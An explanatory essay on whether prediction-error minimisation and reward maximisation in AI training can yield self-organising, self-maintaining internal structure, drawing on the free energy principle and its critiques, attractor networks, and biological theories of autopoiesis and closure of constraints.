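# Whether prediction-error minimisation and reward maximisation can produce self-organising internal structure in AI

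## The question and its basic terms

Almost every modern AI system learns by one of two methods, and many learn by both. In prediction-error minimisation, training adjusts the system to reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it receives. In reward maximisation, training adjusts the system's behaviour to increase the expected sum of a numerical reward. In both cases, a person outside the system picks the goal. Living things seem to work differently. The parts of a bacterium make and repair one another, and if they stop, the bacterium dies. Researchers in AI, neuroscience and theoretical biology disagree about whether ordinary training can produce anything like this, meaning internal parts that constrain each other and an organisation that keeps itself going. The biological vocabulary matters in this debate because people often offer evidence for one property, such as spontaneous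 order, as evidence for another, such as self-repair.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as "output zero if the sum is negative". The weights determine what the network does, and a large language model has billions of them. Nobody writes them by hand. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number calculated from the network's mistakes.

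The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a network might have one weight, *w*, which multiplies its input. If the input is 1, the correct answer is 5 and *w* is 3, the network outputs 3 and the squared error is (5 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the loss is −4, so raising *w* slightly lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves from 3 to 3.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. Training a real network repeats this step a huge number of times on different examples.

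Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that works on sequences. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant the other tokens are to a given token. It then adds information from them to that token's list in proportion to the scores. For example, in "the cup fell off the table and it broke", attention can add information about "cup" to the list for "it". At the end, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next.

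Transformers can also pick up a task from the prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, given "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a model can answer "pain" because the earlier pairs show that the task is translation into French. Doing this changes the model's activations, which are the temporary numbers it computes as it processes the text, but not its weights.

Most deployed models do not train while people use them. The developer fixes the weights before release, and conversations do not change them. A company may save conversations and train a later version on them. Some products keep notes about a user, but these usually go back into the prompt as text. A claim about what an objective produces could therefore concern training, when the weights change, or use, when only the activations change. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

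### The two objectives

The simplest measure of prediction error is the squared error, (actual − predicted)². If a model forecasts 18 degrees and the thermometer reads 21, the squared error is 9. If it forecasts 20, the squared error is 1.

Language models predict probabilities, so they need a different measure of error. The usual choice is the log-loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigned this token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39, and one that assigned it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over a very large amount of text.

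Reward maximisation applies to an agent, a system that takes actions and receives rewards over time. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the standard objective, which is the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here *s* is the agent's starting state, R₀ is the reward now, R₁ is the reward one step later, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a certain reward of 10 two steps away is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 now. If it arrives half the time, it is worth 4.05.

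The two objectives overlap in practice. Many agents learn an estimate of V and correct it with what Gershman calls the reward prediction error: the reward just received, plus γ times the estimated value of the new state, minus the estimated value of the old one. If γ is 0.9 and an agent moves from a state it values at 8 to one it values at 10 without receiving a reward, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1, so the agent raises its estimate for the old state. Such an agent maximises reward partly by minimising a prediction error, although it is predicting its own future reward. Developers of language models generally combine the objectives in sequence, training a model first on next-token prediction and then on rewards, which may come from human ratings or automatic checks of its answers.

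### Four properties and the cases that separate them

Mutual constraint is a relation in which the state or change of each internal part limits what the others can do. The gears of a clock have it, since no gear can turn without turning its neighbours. The weights of a very small network can have it too. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the correct output for an input of 1 is 6. If the first weight is 2, the second has to be 3 for the output to be correct, and if the first rises to 3, the second has to fall to 2. A system can have mutual constraint without organising or repairing itself. A clockmaker arranges the gears of a clock, and they do not repair themselves when they wear down.

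Self-organisation is order that arises from interactions among a system's parts, without a designer planning it in advance. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby coined the modern term "self-organizing system" in 1947 for cases where local interactions between independent elements lead to global patterns. A formal definition is difficult, according to the same review, because people disagree about what counts as a system, as organisation or as the "self". *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* instead discusses when it is useful to describe a system as self-organising.

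Convection is the textbook case of spontaneous order. If someone heats a thin layer of oil evenly from below, warm oil starts to rise in some places and cool oil to sink in others once the temperature difference is large enough. The flow settles into a regular pattern without anyone designing it, and the pattern's units are called Bénard cells after the physicist who studied them. But the moving oil does not make the dish, the burner or the oil itself, and the pattern disappears once the heat goes off. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, makes this distinction: a flame, a vortex or a Bénard cell may show spontaneous order, but it does not produce or repair the constraints that sustain it.

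Self-maintenance is a system's capacity to preserve or restore its own organisation after disturbance or over time. It differs from keeping some quantity steady, though the two are easily confused. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 will bring a room back to temperature after someone opens a window. But the thermostat does not maintain itself, because nothing in its operation would repair its switch if the switch corroded.

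Flames are harder to classify. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, quote the philosopher Mark Bickhard's description of a candle flame. The flame keeps itself above the temperature needed for combustion, vaporises wax into fresh fuel, and creates an air current that pulls in oxygen and carries off waste. Bickhard counts this as self-maintenance. Mossio and Bich also cite authors who reply that outside conditions are enough to explain what such structures do, so the structures contribute nothing to their own existence. Mossio and Bich regard the question as unsettled. On the broad definition given above, the flame seems to qualify in a weak sense, since it helps maintain the conditions it needs, although it has no machinery that it has built.

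That stronger requirement is closure of constraints. The standard account is Montévil and Mossio's *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015), which develops the idea in steps.

A constraint is something that changes how a process goes but is not changed by it, at least over the time the process takes. *Biological Organization* (Bich, 2024) uses the example of a pipe that carries water from a pond to a distant tank. The pipe directs the water, and the flow does not alter the pipe. Similarly, an enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out in its original form. The definition needs the time scale because enzymes do break down eventually, though not during the reaction.

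One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that produces or repairs the features the first needs to function. For example, cells make enzymes with ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins by following a strand of messenger RNA. Assembly uses up neither the ribosomes nor the RNA, so both are constraints on making the enzyme, and the enzyme depends on them.

A set of constraints is closed when each member depends directly on at least one other member, at least one other member depends on it, and the set does not split into two separate closed sets. Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with a network of five constraints. One helps to produce others but depends on none of them, and another depends on others but helps to produce none. These two belong to the surroundings, however much they affect the system, and only the remaining three form a closed set.

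The definition rules out many cycles. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes and seas, and evaporation returns water to the clouds. These are stages in one chain of transformations, and the cycle does not produce the slope of the ground that steers the river. A river does dig its bed, but Mossio and Bich argue that the cycle would exist even if rivers did not do this. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) describes candles, tornadoes, Bénard cells and the water cycle as having a closure of processes but not necessarily a closure of constraints. The definition rules out machines for a similar reason. A car's engine channels the energy of burning fuel into motion, but cars do not construct the parts that channel it, as *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) points out. Montévil and Mossio add that a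 computer's components survive when someone takes it apart.

A living cell passes this test. Its proteins constantly degrade, and the cell replaces them using machinery made largely of other proteins, which it also has to replace. A system can have closure and still depend on its surroundings. A cell needs a constant supply of food and energy, and it relies on outside conditions that it did not create.

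In the biological literature, Mossio and Bich reserve "self-organisation" for physical patterns that appear spontaneously, such as convection. They deny that closure is a case of it, because cells are far too complex to appear that way. By the wider definition above, a cell does organise itself, since no designer arranged it. Authors who seem to disagree about whether cells self-organise may therefore disagree only about what the word means.

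### What "outside" can mean

People who complain that an AI system's objective comes from outside may have any of three things in mind.

An "outside objective" is a training goal that a designer sets and the system does not. An engineer chooses the loss formula, much as a homeowner chooses the temperature on a thermostat. Gershman contrasts the usual objectives, which make no reference to the agent and so could be used to score any agent, with a proposed alternative that depends on the agent's own state. Under this alternative, the agent picks goals where it expects to do better than its current estimates predict, and a goal becomes less attractive once the agent has mastered it. Such an agent would choose its own goals, but a designer would still have written the rule it uses to choose them.

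Or they may mean that the signal comes from outside the agent. In a video game the score comes from the game, and for a language model the correct next token comes from text that other people wrote. Some designers also give agents an extra "intrinsic" reward based on the agent's own prediction errors, to encourage exploration. That signal is internal even though the goal is not the agent's own. Whether a signal counts as internal also depends on what the modeller includes in the agent. Gershman notes that a modeller can treat even hunger as part of the environment by counting only the part that makes decisions as the agent.

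Finally, they may mean that someone else keeps the system running. A language model needs electricity, cooling, replacement chips and a stored copy of its weights, and people supply all of these.

A system can set its own goals, produce its own signals or maintain itself without doing the other two. When a robot vacuum cleaner drives itself back to its charger, it is following a goal set by the manufacturer and a low-battery signal from its own circuits, but the owner pays for the electricity and replaces the worn brushes. An AI system that chose all its own goals could still depend entirely on technicians for its upkeep, and a bacterium rebuilds itself without choosing goals in any ordinary sense.

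### The dispute

Vieira and Gabora (2026) argue in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness* that theories based on prediction and reward account well for perception and action but "leave under-specified the mechanisms" by which a system's components come to constrain one another and stabilise a single world model. A world model is the internal structure that represents how the environment changes and responds to action. Others think that prediction or reward is enough. The neuroscientist Karl Friston claims that any system that persists as a distinct thing behaves as if it minimised variational free energy, an upper bound on how surprising its inputs are under its model. This quantity often reduces to a weighted prediction error. David Silver and colleagues argue in *Reward is enough* (2021) that an agent that learns to maximise reward in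 a rich enough environment will develop the abilities that people associate with intelligence, because it needs them to get the reward.

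## The free energy principle and the self-organising networks derived from it

Friston's free energy principle is an ambitious attempt to link self-organisation to the reduction of prediction error. If it is right, anything that holds itself together, from a bacterium to a brain, can be described as predicting its surroundings. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, trace how the principle grew over about fifteen years from an informal argument about brains into a mathematical argument about persisting systems in general.

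### From persistence to inference

The argument starts with a system whose state changes partly by rule and partly at random. The rule-governed part is called the flow, and it gives the direction and speed of change from each state. The system persists if it has a steady state, meaning that the probability of finding it in any given condition stays the same over time. A healthy person's temperature, for example, is nearly always close to 37°C. Staying like this takes a constant supply of energy, so physicists call it a non-equilibrium steady state. As Millidge and colleagues point out, proponents take the existence of this steady state as an axiom, without trying to explain how it arises, and ask how the system must then behave.

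Given a steady state, every condition has a surprisal, −ln *p*, where *p* is its long-run probability. This is the same formula as a language model's log-loss, but here *p* comes from the system's own long-run behaviour. In the simplest case the flow is then

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇I(x)

where I is the surprisal, ∇I is its slope and Γ is the strength of the random disturbances. The Γ part moves the system towards less surprising conditions. The Q part, called solenoidal flow, carries it around among equally surprising ones, like a marble circling inside a bowl without rising or falling.

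Suppose someone's temperature varies around 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Γ is 0.1 per hour. At 38 degrees the slope of the surprisal is (38 − 37)/0.5² = 4, so the temperature tends to fall by 0.4 degrees an hour. At 36.5 degrees the slope is −2, so it tends to rise by 0.2 degrees an hour. If random disturbances keep pushing the temperature around and it still stays near 37, it has to drift back on average. The formula gives the rate of that drift without modelling sweating or shivering.

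The next step is to divide the world into four groups of states. External states belong to the surroundings and internal states to the system. These two groups never affect each other directly. Sensory states carry influence inwards and active states carry it outwards. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) gives the example of a bacillus, where the internal states are inside the cell, the sensory states are its surface and the active states are the protein filaments beneath the surface.

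Together, the sensory and active states are supposed to form a Markov blanket. This means that once someone knows the state of the blanket, *b*, learning the internal states μ would tell them nothing more about the external states η:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

For example, a submarine's crew knows the sea only through its sonar. If the crew reacts only to the current reading, an observer who already has that reading learns nothing more about the sea by asking the crew.

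For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over what is happening outside. If these match up one to one, an observer can read the second off the first. Proponents therefore say that the internal states encode a "belief" about the outside, though this does not require any thought. Variational free energy measures how good the belief is:

F = −ln p(b) + D(q ‖ p)

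The first term is the surprisal of the blanket's state. The second is the gap between the belief *q* and the distribution that Bayes' rule would give for the same reading. The gap is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprisal.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a rock ahead of the submarine. The sonar pings 90% of the time when there is a rock and 10% of the time when there isn't. The probability of a ping is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so a ping has a surprisal of 1.35. If the crew hears a ping and still thinks the chance of a rock is 20%, F is 1.86. Bayes' rule gives 69%, and if the crew adopts that figure, F falls to 1.35. No other belief gives a lower F, but the crew can steer towards water where pings are rarer.

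F also equals inaccuracy plus complexity. Inaccuracy is how badly the belief predicts the reading, and complexity is how far the belief has moved from its starting point. At 69%, inaccuracy is 0.78 and complexity is 0.57. When all the distributions are bell curves, inaccuracy consists mostly of squared prediction errors, each divided by the expected variance of that error.

The last step replaces the surprisal in the flow equation with F. The average flow of the internal and active states then approximately follows the downward slope of F. The internal states change as if they were updating a belief, and the active states change as if they were keeping the sensory input unsurprising.

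### The direction of the argument

The argument assumes that a system persists and concludes that one can describe it as lowering free energy, so it does not show that every system that lowers free energy will persist.

Friston and colleagues say the principle is not that self-organisation minimises free energy, only that it "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference". Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, add that the principle leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a sympathetic review, calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. A physicist can use least action to simulate the path of a ball, though not to learn how to throw one.

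"Minimising free energy" can also refer to two different quantities. In the free energy principle, *p* describes the system's own steady state, so a condition is surprising if the system would rarely be in it while it persists, such as a body temperature of 30 degrees. In machine learning, *p* usually comes from a model of data that a designer chose, such as English text. A language model's surprisal on text can keep falling while the cooling system in its data centre breaks down, because chip temperature does not appear in its loss. Evidence that a network minimises free energy in the machine-learning sense is therefore not evidence that it keeps itself within the conditions it needs.

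Friston and colleagues explain that an engineer can go from free energy to stability by writing down a desired steady state, treating it as the model, and solving the resulting equations to get a simulated system that approximately settles into that state. But the engineer has chosen the steady state, and the computer that solves the equations needs its own upkeep. Some biologists object more broadly that the principle leaves out self-production. Convection cells, for example, do not produce themselves, yet Millidge and colleagues list them as non-equilibrium steady states.

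### Objections to the mathematics

Critics also dispute the derivation. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) argued in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that two of its conditions are logically independent. The causal condition is that internal and external states do not act on each other directly. The statistical condition is that they are statistically independent given the current state of the blanket. Early presentations of the principle treated the statistical condition as a consequence of the causal one.

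The submarine example shows why it isn't if the crew has a memory, such as a chart. Suppose today's sonar reading shows open water, but the chart marks a reef that the sonar picked up yesterday. The chart gives an observer information about the sea that today's reading does not, even though everything on it came through the sonar.

Friston and colleagues replied that this is generally true, but that the principle applies only to systems that meet both conditions. They admitted that early versions had not made this explicit. Biehl and colleagues had also noted that the gap D between the belief and the correct distribution can be arbitrarily large. Friston and colleagues replied that its size doesn't matter if it is the same everywhere, because adding a constant to F does not change its slope, but they conceded that nothing guarantees a constant gap.

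How many systems meet both conditions? Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, worked this out for some of the simplest systems that could qualify, in which all influences are linear and weak. Take a system with one state of each kind. To a second-order approximation, it has a blanket only if

(effect of *s* on η × effect of *s* on μ) + (effect of *a* on η × effect of *a* on μ) = 0

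where *s* is the sensory state and *a* the active state. If all four effects have a strength of 0.1, the sum is 0.02 and there is no blanket. If one of them is −0.1 instead, the two products cancel and there is one. A one-way loop, in which the outside affects the senses, the senses affect the inside, the inside affects action and action affects the outside, also works because each product contains a zero. Most other combinations of strengths fail.

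The derivation that Aguilera and colleagues examined also requires that solenoidal flow does not link the four groups. They found that this makes influences between the groups symmetric, so if a cell's surface affects its interior, the interior must affect the surface equally strongly. Living things have many asymmetric influences, which help them keep their insides different from their surroundings and control what passes in and out.

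Their other main objection is that several papers misinterpreted an average. The derivation gives the average flow over all the occasions when the blanket is in a particular state, but these papers treated it as the way the average state changes over time. For example, when a playground swing passes its lowest point, it is moving forwards half the time and backwards half the time, so its average velocity there is zero, even though it never stops there. Averaging discards the swing's history, which determines where it goes next.

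In the weakly coupled linear systems, the average flow matched the change of the average only if there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it. Aguilera and colleagues also gave a two-variable example in which the system spirals towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel fully accept the point about averages. They trace the confusion to the notation in an earlier paper and argue that the principle needs only a weaker claim, about the average flow itself. However, Aguilera and colleagues had already considered this claim, and the spiral shows that it can fail to describe what a system does. The reply removes a mathematical error from the principle, but the principle then explains less about the behaviour of any particular system.

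Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, defend the blankets. They accept that a lack of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and derive the exact conditions under which it does produce one. One condition involves two lists of numbers, which record how an external state and an internal state are each linked to the sensory states. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results must give zero. They argue that this becomes likely in large systems if most parts interact only with their neighbours, because the lists then consist mostly of zeros. For example, if each list has three non-zero entries in random places, the chance that the two lists have no non-zero entries in the same position is 29% for lists of 10 entries and 99% for lists of 1,000.

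On this basis, *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones. That conclusion seems premature, because the total has to be zero for every pair of an internal and an external state, and larger systems have more pairs. Whether this holds in real systems depends on how they are connected, which Heins and Da Costa leave to future work.

Friston responded that linear models describe living things poorly. Heins then joined some of the critics to test two non-linear models with six variables each in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022). They measured how much information the inside and outside still share when the state of the blanket is known. This quantity is zero if there is a blanket and positive if there isn't.

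Their first model was a pair of linked Lorenz systems, which are equations with chaotic behaviour. Friston and others had previously found a blanket in a bell-curve approximation of this model, but ten million simulated trajectories showed that the model itself does not have one. The second model was a network of six two-valued units, which the researchers ran with 10,000 random sets of connections. The network had a blanket at equilibrium, but the further it was from equilibrium, the further it tended to be from having one. This is a problem for the principle, since living things are far from equilibrium. But the network had only six variables, so the result does not refute the argument about large systems.

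Some proponents now define the blanket differently. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, concede that steady states generally lack blankets even when the inside and outside have no direct contact. They instead require the inside and outside to be independent given the boundary's entire history. The submarine with a chart passes this test, because an observer with the complete sonar and steering logs would learn nothing more about the sea from the chart.

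This version avoids the objection about steady states, since such a blanket exists whenever the inside and outside have no direct contact and their random disturbances are independent. But these conditions are very easy to meet. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket indicates a possible way of dividing a system in two "and nothing else". Their algorithm for finding blankets in data correctly labels the parts of a burning fuse, which uses up the material it depends on, so a system can have a blanket and still destroy itself.

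### Attractor networks built from the principle

Spisak and Friston (2026), in *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, derive a working neural network from the principle. The network's behaviour in simulations does not depend on how common Markov blankets are in nature, so it is separate evidence about what reducing prediction error can produce.

An attractor is a state towards which a system's nearby states converge, like the bottom of a bowl for a marble. An attractor network stores patterns as attractors. If it has stored a picture of a 7 and receives a smudged version, its activity can settle into the clean one. Spisak and Friston call this settling operational self-organisation, because it takes place in a network that already exists. They use the term adaptive self-organisation for a network that builds itself from local interactions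 and keeps changing its structure as it learns.

To derive their network, they divide the inside of a system into nodes and give each node its own blanket, so that every other node is part of its outside. Each node has a state σ between −1 and 1 and a bias *b*, which is its tendency towards one end or the other. The weight Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the influence of node *j* on node *i*. A node adds its bias to its weighted inputs:

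θᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼσⱼ

The node then takes a random state whose average is L(θᵢ) = coth θᵢ − 1/θᵢ, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For example, if a node has a bias of 0.5 and two neighbours with states 1 and −0.5 and weights 2 and 1, then θᵢ = 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 2, and the node's average state is L(2), or about 0.54. Spisak and Friston show that this update minimises the node's own free energy.

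The weights change more slowly, according to the rule

change in Jᵢⱼ = α(σᵢ − L(θᵢ))σⱼ

where α is the learning rate. The part in brackets is a prediction error, the difference between the node's actual state and the average its inputs predict. If the actual state is 0.9, the error is about 0.36. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight from the first neighbour rises by 0.0036 and the weight from the second falls by 0.0018. Each node needs only its own state and the signals that reach it, much as in predictive coding networks. No calculation of a loss for the whole network is involved.

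This rule tends to make the attractors nearly orthogonal, meaning that they overlap very little. Suppose a network has learned an image with four pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1), and then receives (1, 1, 1, −1). The images are similar, so the network already predicts part of the second one. In the ideal case it predicts (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which leaves an error of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5). Multiplying this error by the first image pixel by pixel and adding the results gives zero, so the two do not overlap. Since the weights learn only from the error, the network stores what is new about the second image. It can still reconstruct the second image by combining attractors.

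In their first simulation, Spisak and Friston trained a network of 25 nodes on two five-by-five images with a correlation of 0.77. The resulting attractors had a correlation of −0.19. The network could recover the images from noisy versions and could also reconstruct a third, unseen image by combining the two attractors.

The second simulation used one handwritten example of each digit from 0 to 9 for training and another 1,787 digits for testing. Spisak and Friston tried 380 combinations of input strength and precision, which controls how random the nodes are. At high precision, the attractors copied the training images. At low precision, there was only one attractor. At intermediate precision, the attractors were nearly orthogonal and some digits shared one, as 5 and 7 did in one example. The simulations therefore show that orthogonality depends on a setting the experimenter chooses, although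 Spisak and Friston call it an "unavoidable result" of minimising free energy in systems like theirs.

The network can also learn the order of its inputs. Training on the digits 1, 2 and 3 in rapid rotation made its weights asymmetric, so one node could affect another more strongly than it was affected in return. When the network then ran without input, it produced variations of the three digits in the same order. A larger network, with 4,096 nodes, learned 400 photographs of 40 people's faces and could recover a person's identity from an image so noisy that a human would struggle to recognise it. The networks could store many more patterns than a classic attractor network, which is limited to about 14 for every 100 nodes.

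The simulation most relevant to self-maintenance concerns catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. Spisak and Friston trained a network on the ten digits, then ran it without input for as long as it had trained, leaving learning switched on. They expected it to move between its attractors and strengthen them. Afterwards, its weights and its performance on old and new digits had changed very little, although some attractors had become less distinct.

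This shows that what the network had learned can last without further input, but the network never had to learn a second task, so this did not test catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense. Under the learning rule, a node's state without input is on average equal to its prediction, so the average weight change is close to zero. The weights may have lasted simply because little was pushing them to change. To show that the network actively preserves its organisation, researchers would need to damage the weights and see whether they recover.

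Spisak and Friston say that their network emerges without "explicitly imposed learning or inference rules". But they derive those rules by adding assumptions to the free energy principle. They assume that each state lies between −1 and 1 and follows a particular probability distribution, that signals between nodes are simple multiples of the sender's state, and that incoming evidence adds to the bias. They defend the distribution as the one that assumes least about a bounded quantity with a known average, and describe the whole set-up as an example. Other choices would give other networks. They also chose the learning rate, the precision and the training images.

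The network has mutual constraint, since each node's state depends on the states of the others, and its attractors are a form of self-organisation, because nobody designed them individually. Its adaptive self-organisation is more limited than the definition suggests, because learning changes the weights but the network cannot add, replace or repair nodes.

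## The biological argument that self-sustaining organisation must be produced from within

Spisak and Friston's network cannot make or repair its own nodes. Some theoretical biologists and philosophers think that any system trained towards an outside objective has the same limitation. They argue that a self-sustaining organisation must produce its own working parts, not just adjust parts that someone else supplied. Their argument comes from a theory of what distinguishes living things from everything else.

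### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things differ from other things in how their parts are related, not in what they are made of. They called this relation autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which must continually regenerate the network and separate the system from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that the reactions need.

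A cell constantly replaces its molecules, but the pattern of relations among them lasts. As Bich explains, Maturana and Varela's tradition calls this pattern the system's organisation and calls the particular materials its structure. A crystal forms spontaneously and keeps its shape, but it isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't keep remaking the processes that formed it.

Montévil and Mossio think this definition is too vague because it doesn't specify which things in a cell form the circle, or how the circle relates to the matter and energy flowing through the cell. It could therefore apply to almost any circular chain of events. To make it more precise, they borrow two ideas. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had separated the causes that bring about a change from the material that undergoes it, and argued that only the causes have to come from inside an organism. For example, an enzyme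 that splits a sugar has to come from inside, but the sugar doesn't.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that work requires constraints. Petrol that burns in the open only heats the air, but petrol that burns in an engine pushes a piston, because the cylinder restricts where the hot gas can go. Someone has to build the engine's cylinder, whereas a cell uses the work to build its own constraints.

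### Closure in a simplified cell

A constraint, in Montévil and Mossio's sense, affects a process but keeps its own form while the process lasts. Blood vessels qualify because oxygen would spread through the body only by diffusion without them, and carrying oxygen does not change their shape. The heart is harder to classify because it seems to give its own energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio reply that the chemical energy in the heart muscle belongs to the process, since each beat uses some of it. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which directs that energy and is nearly the same after a beat as before.

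Constraints can form a closed set, as in a simplified bacterium with only three. An enzyme speeds up the production of lipids, the fatty molecules that make up the membrane. The membrane keeps in the salts and raw materials that new ribosomes need to assemble. The ribosomes make the enzyme and, through it, maintain the membrane. The times below are illustrative.

| Constraint | What it acts on | How long that takes | What it depends on | How long that takes to act |
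|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Production of a lipid | 0.001 seconds | Ribosomes | 20 seconds |
| Membrane | Assembly of a ribosome | 120 seconds | Enzyme | 0.001 seconds |
| Ribosomes | Production of an enzyme | 20 seconds | Membrane | 120 seconds |

Each of these is a constraint only over a suitable period. Partway through a reaction, the enzyme's form is changed because it is attached to the molecule it acts on, but it returns to normal after a thousandth of a second.

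The set is closed because the three depend on one another in a single loop. Each link in the loop is direct, as Montévil and Mossio require. The membrane depends directly on the enzyme but only indirectly on the ribosomes, because the enzyme acts after the ribosomes have finished acting. Montévil and Mossio suspect that a system connected only by indirect links would be too loose to maintain anything as complex as an organism.

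The enzyme depends on a process much slower than its own, while the membrane depends on one much faster. Subtracting the last column from the third gives −19.999 for the enzyme, 119.999 for the membrane and −100 for the ribosomes. These differences add up to zero, as they must in any single closed loop, because the two columns contain the same times in a different order. So unless every process in the loop takes equally long, some members must depend on slower processes and others on faster ones.

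A structure that depends on a faster process needs that process to keep running. The membrane lasts only if the enzyme keeps making lipids. Montévil and Mossio conclude that no one can describe closure at a single moment. An investigator has to follow the system long enough to see its parts both act and get replaced.

### The argument against outside objectives

If we apply this account to AI, we get an argument with three premises:

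1. An organism's constraints come from the very activity that they constrain.
2. People supply a trained network's starting weights, loss, hardware and optimiser, the program that changes the weights.
3. Training only adjusts values within the frame that people have supplied.

If a self-sustaining organisation must make its own constraints, as an organism does, then training does not produce one, however low the loss or high the reward.

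A neural network such as a language model does not meet the definition of closure, because its constraints do not depend on each other in a loop. The weights are constraints because they direct the computation while the model writes an answer and do not change during it. The optimiser's rule for changing the weights is also a constraint, because it directs the training that produces them and stays the same. The weights depend on this rule, but neither the rule nor the chips depend on the weights.

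In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) makes a version of this argument about AI in general. A cell's first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. But a person chose the language model's goal, even if it is as broad as finding patterns in text to complete phrases.

Jaeger also points out that computer engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. Cells have no such separation. DNA encodes the enzymes that read DNA, as if a computer's program built the processor that runs it. These enzymes work only if they fold into the right shape, which depends on conditions throughout the cell that the DNA does not specify. A person can store a program, delete it and reload it without affecting how well it runs, but a cell has to keep working to stay intact.

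Jaeger argues that a larger model may need more computation, and its output may be harder to predict, but its parts still don't build the constraints on one another. He also concludes that AI of the current kind is extremely unlikely to reach general intelligence. That conclusion requires a further premise, that only self-producing systems can be generally intelligent, which the argument about closure does not support. An AI system could be very good at solving problems and still rely on technicians to replace its parts.

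### The argument against the free energy principle

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that the free energy principle does not avoid this problem, even though it describes anything that persists, designed or not, as if it were reducing surprise. The principle explains an organism's survival as a kind of stability under disturbance, which a pendulum can also have. It therefore does not distinguish a mechanism that keeps some quantity steady from an agent that produces itself.

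Nave traces the problem to the assumption that fixed parts and fixed rules make a thing what it is. Organisms survive by replacing their parts, and what they can do changes in ways that no one could list beforehand. Nave concludes that no fixed set of equations can cover everything an organism might do. The objection therefore applies to the free energy principle and would also count against other theories that describe living things with unchanging equations.

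Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer belong to the enactive school, which holds that minds grow out of the way living bodies maintain themselves. They argue that the free energy principle does not account for history, because it assumes a steady state, whereas a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly or a person who learns to drive changes which conditions are possible for them. They also deny that having a Markov blanket amounts to self-production, because a blanket is a pattern of statistical independence and can exist even if no part of the system makes any other part. They consider the enactive theory and the free energy principle incompatible in their current forms, but say they have not ruled out a future version of the principle that accounts for history.

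Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, reply that it is too soon to call the theories incompatible. They agree that the principle also applies to pendulums, but they distinguish between systems that can merely be described as making inferences and systems that choose actions based on their expected results. One example of the second kind is a simulated bacterium that learned to follow chemicals by minimising the free energy it expected in the future. To account for history, they suggest modelling organisms as systems that keep moving between patterns of activity without settling into any, though they know of no one who has built such models. The simulated bacterium is a limited reply to Nave, because it shows how an agent can learn to regulate its behaviour but not how it could produce its own body.

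### Where an organisation came from and what sustains it now

The premise that organisms make their own constraints needs qualifying. Natural selection shaped organisms from outside, and a new bacterium gets its first membrane, ribosomes and DNA from its parent. Bich acknowledges that organisms can inherit some constraints, though they build most of them during their own lives. If an outside origin ruled out self-sustaining organisation, no organism would have it.

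The natural reply is that closure concerns how a system maintains itself now, which is how Bich describes the theory's focus. Suppose a chemist assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule. Every part would have come from outside, but the bacterium would have closure once it started replacing its own parts. *A Matter of Time* notes that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, but the definition of closure doesn't rule it out.

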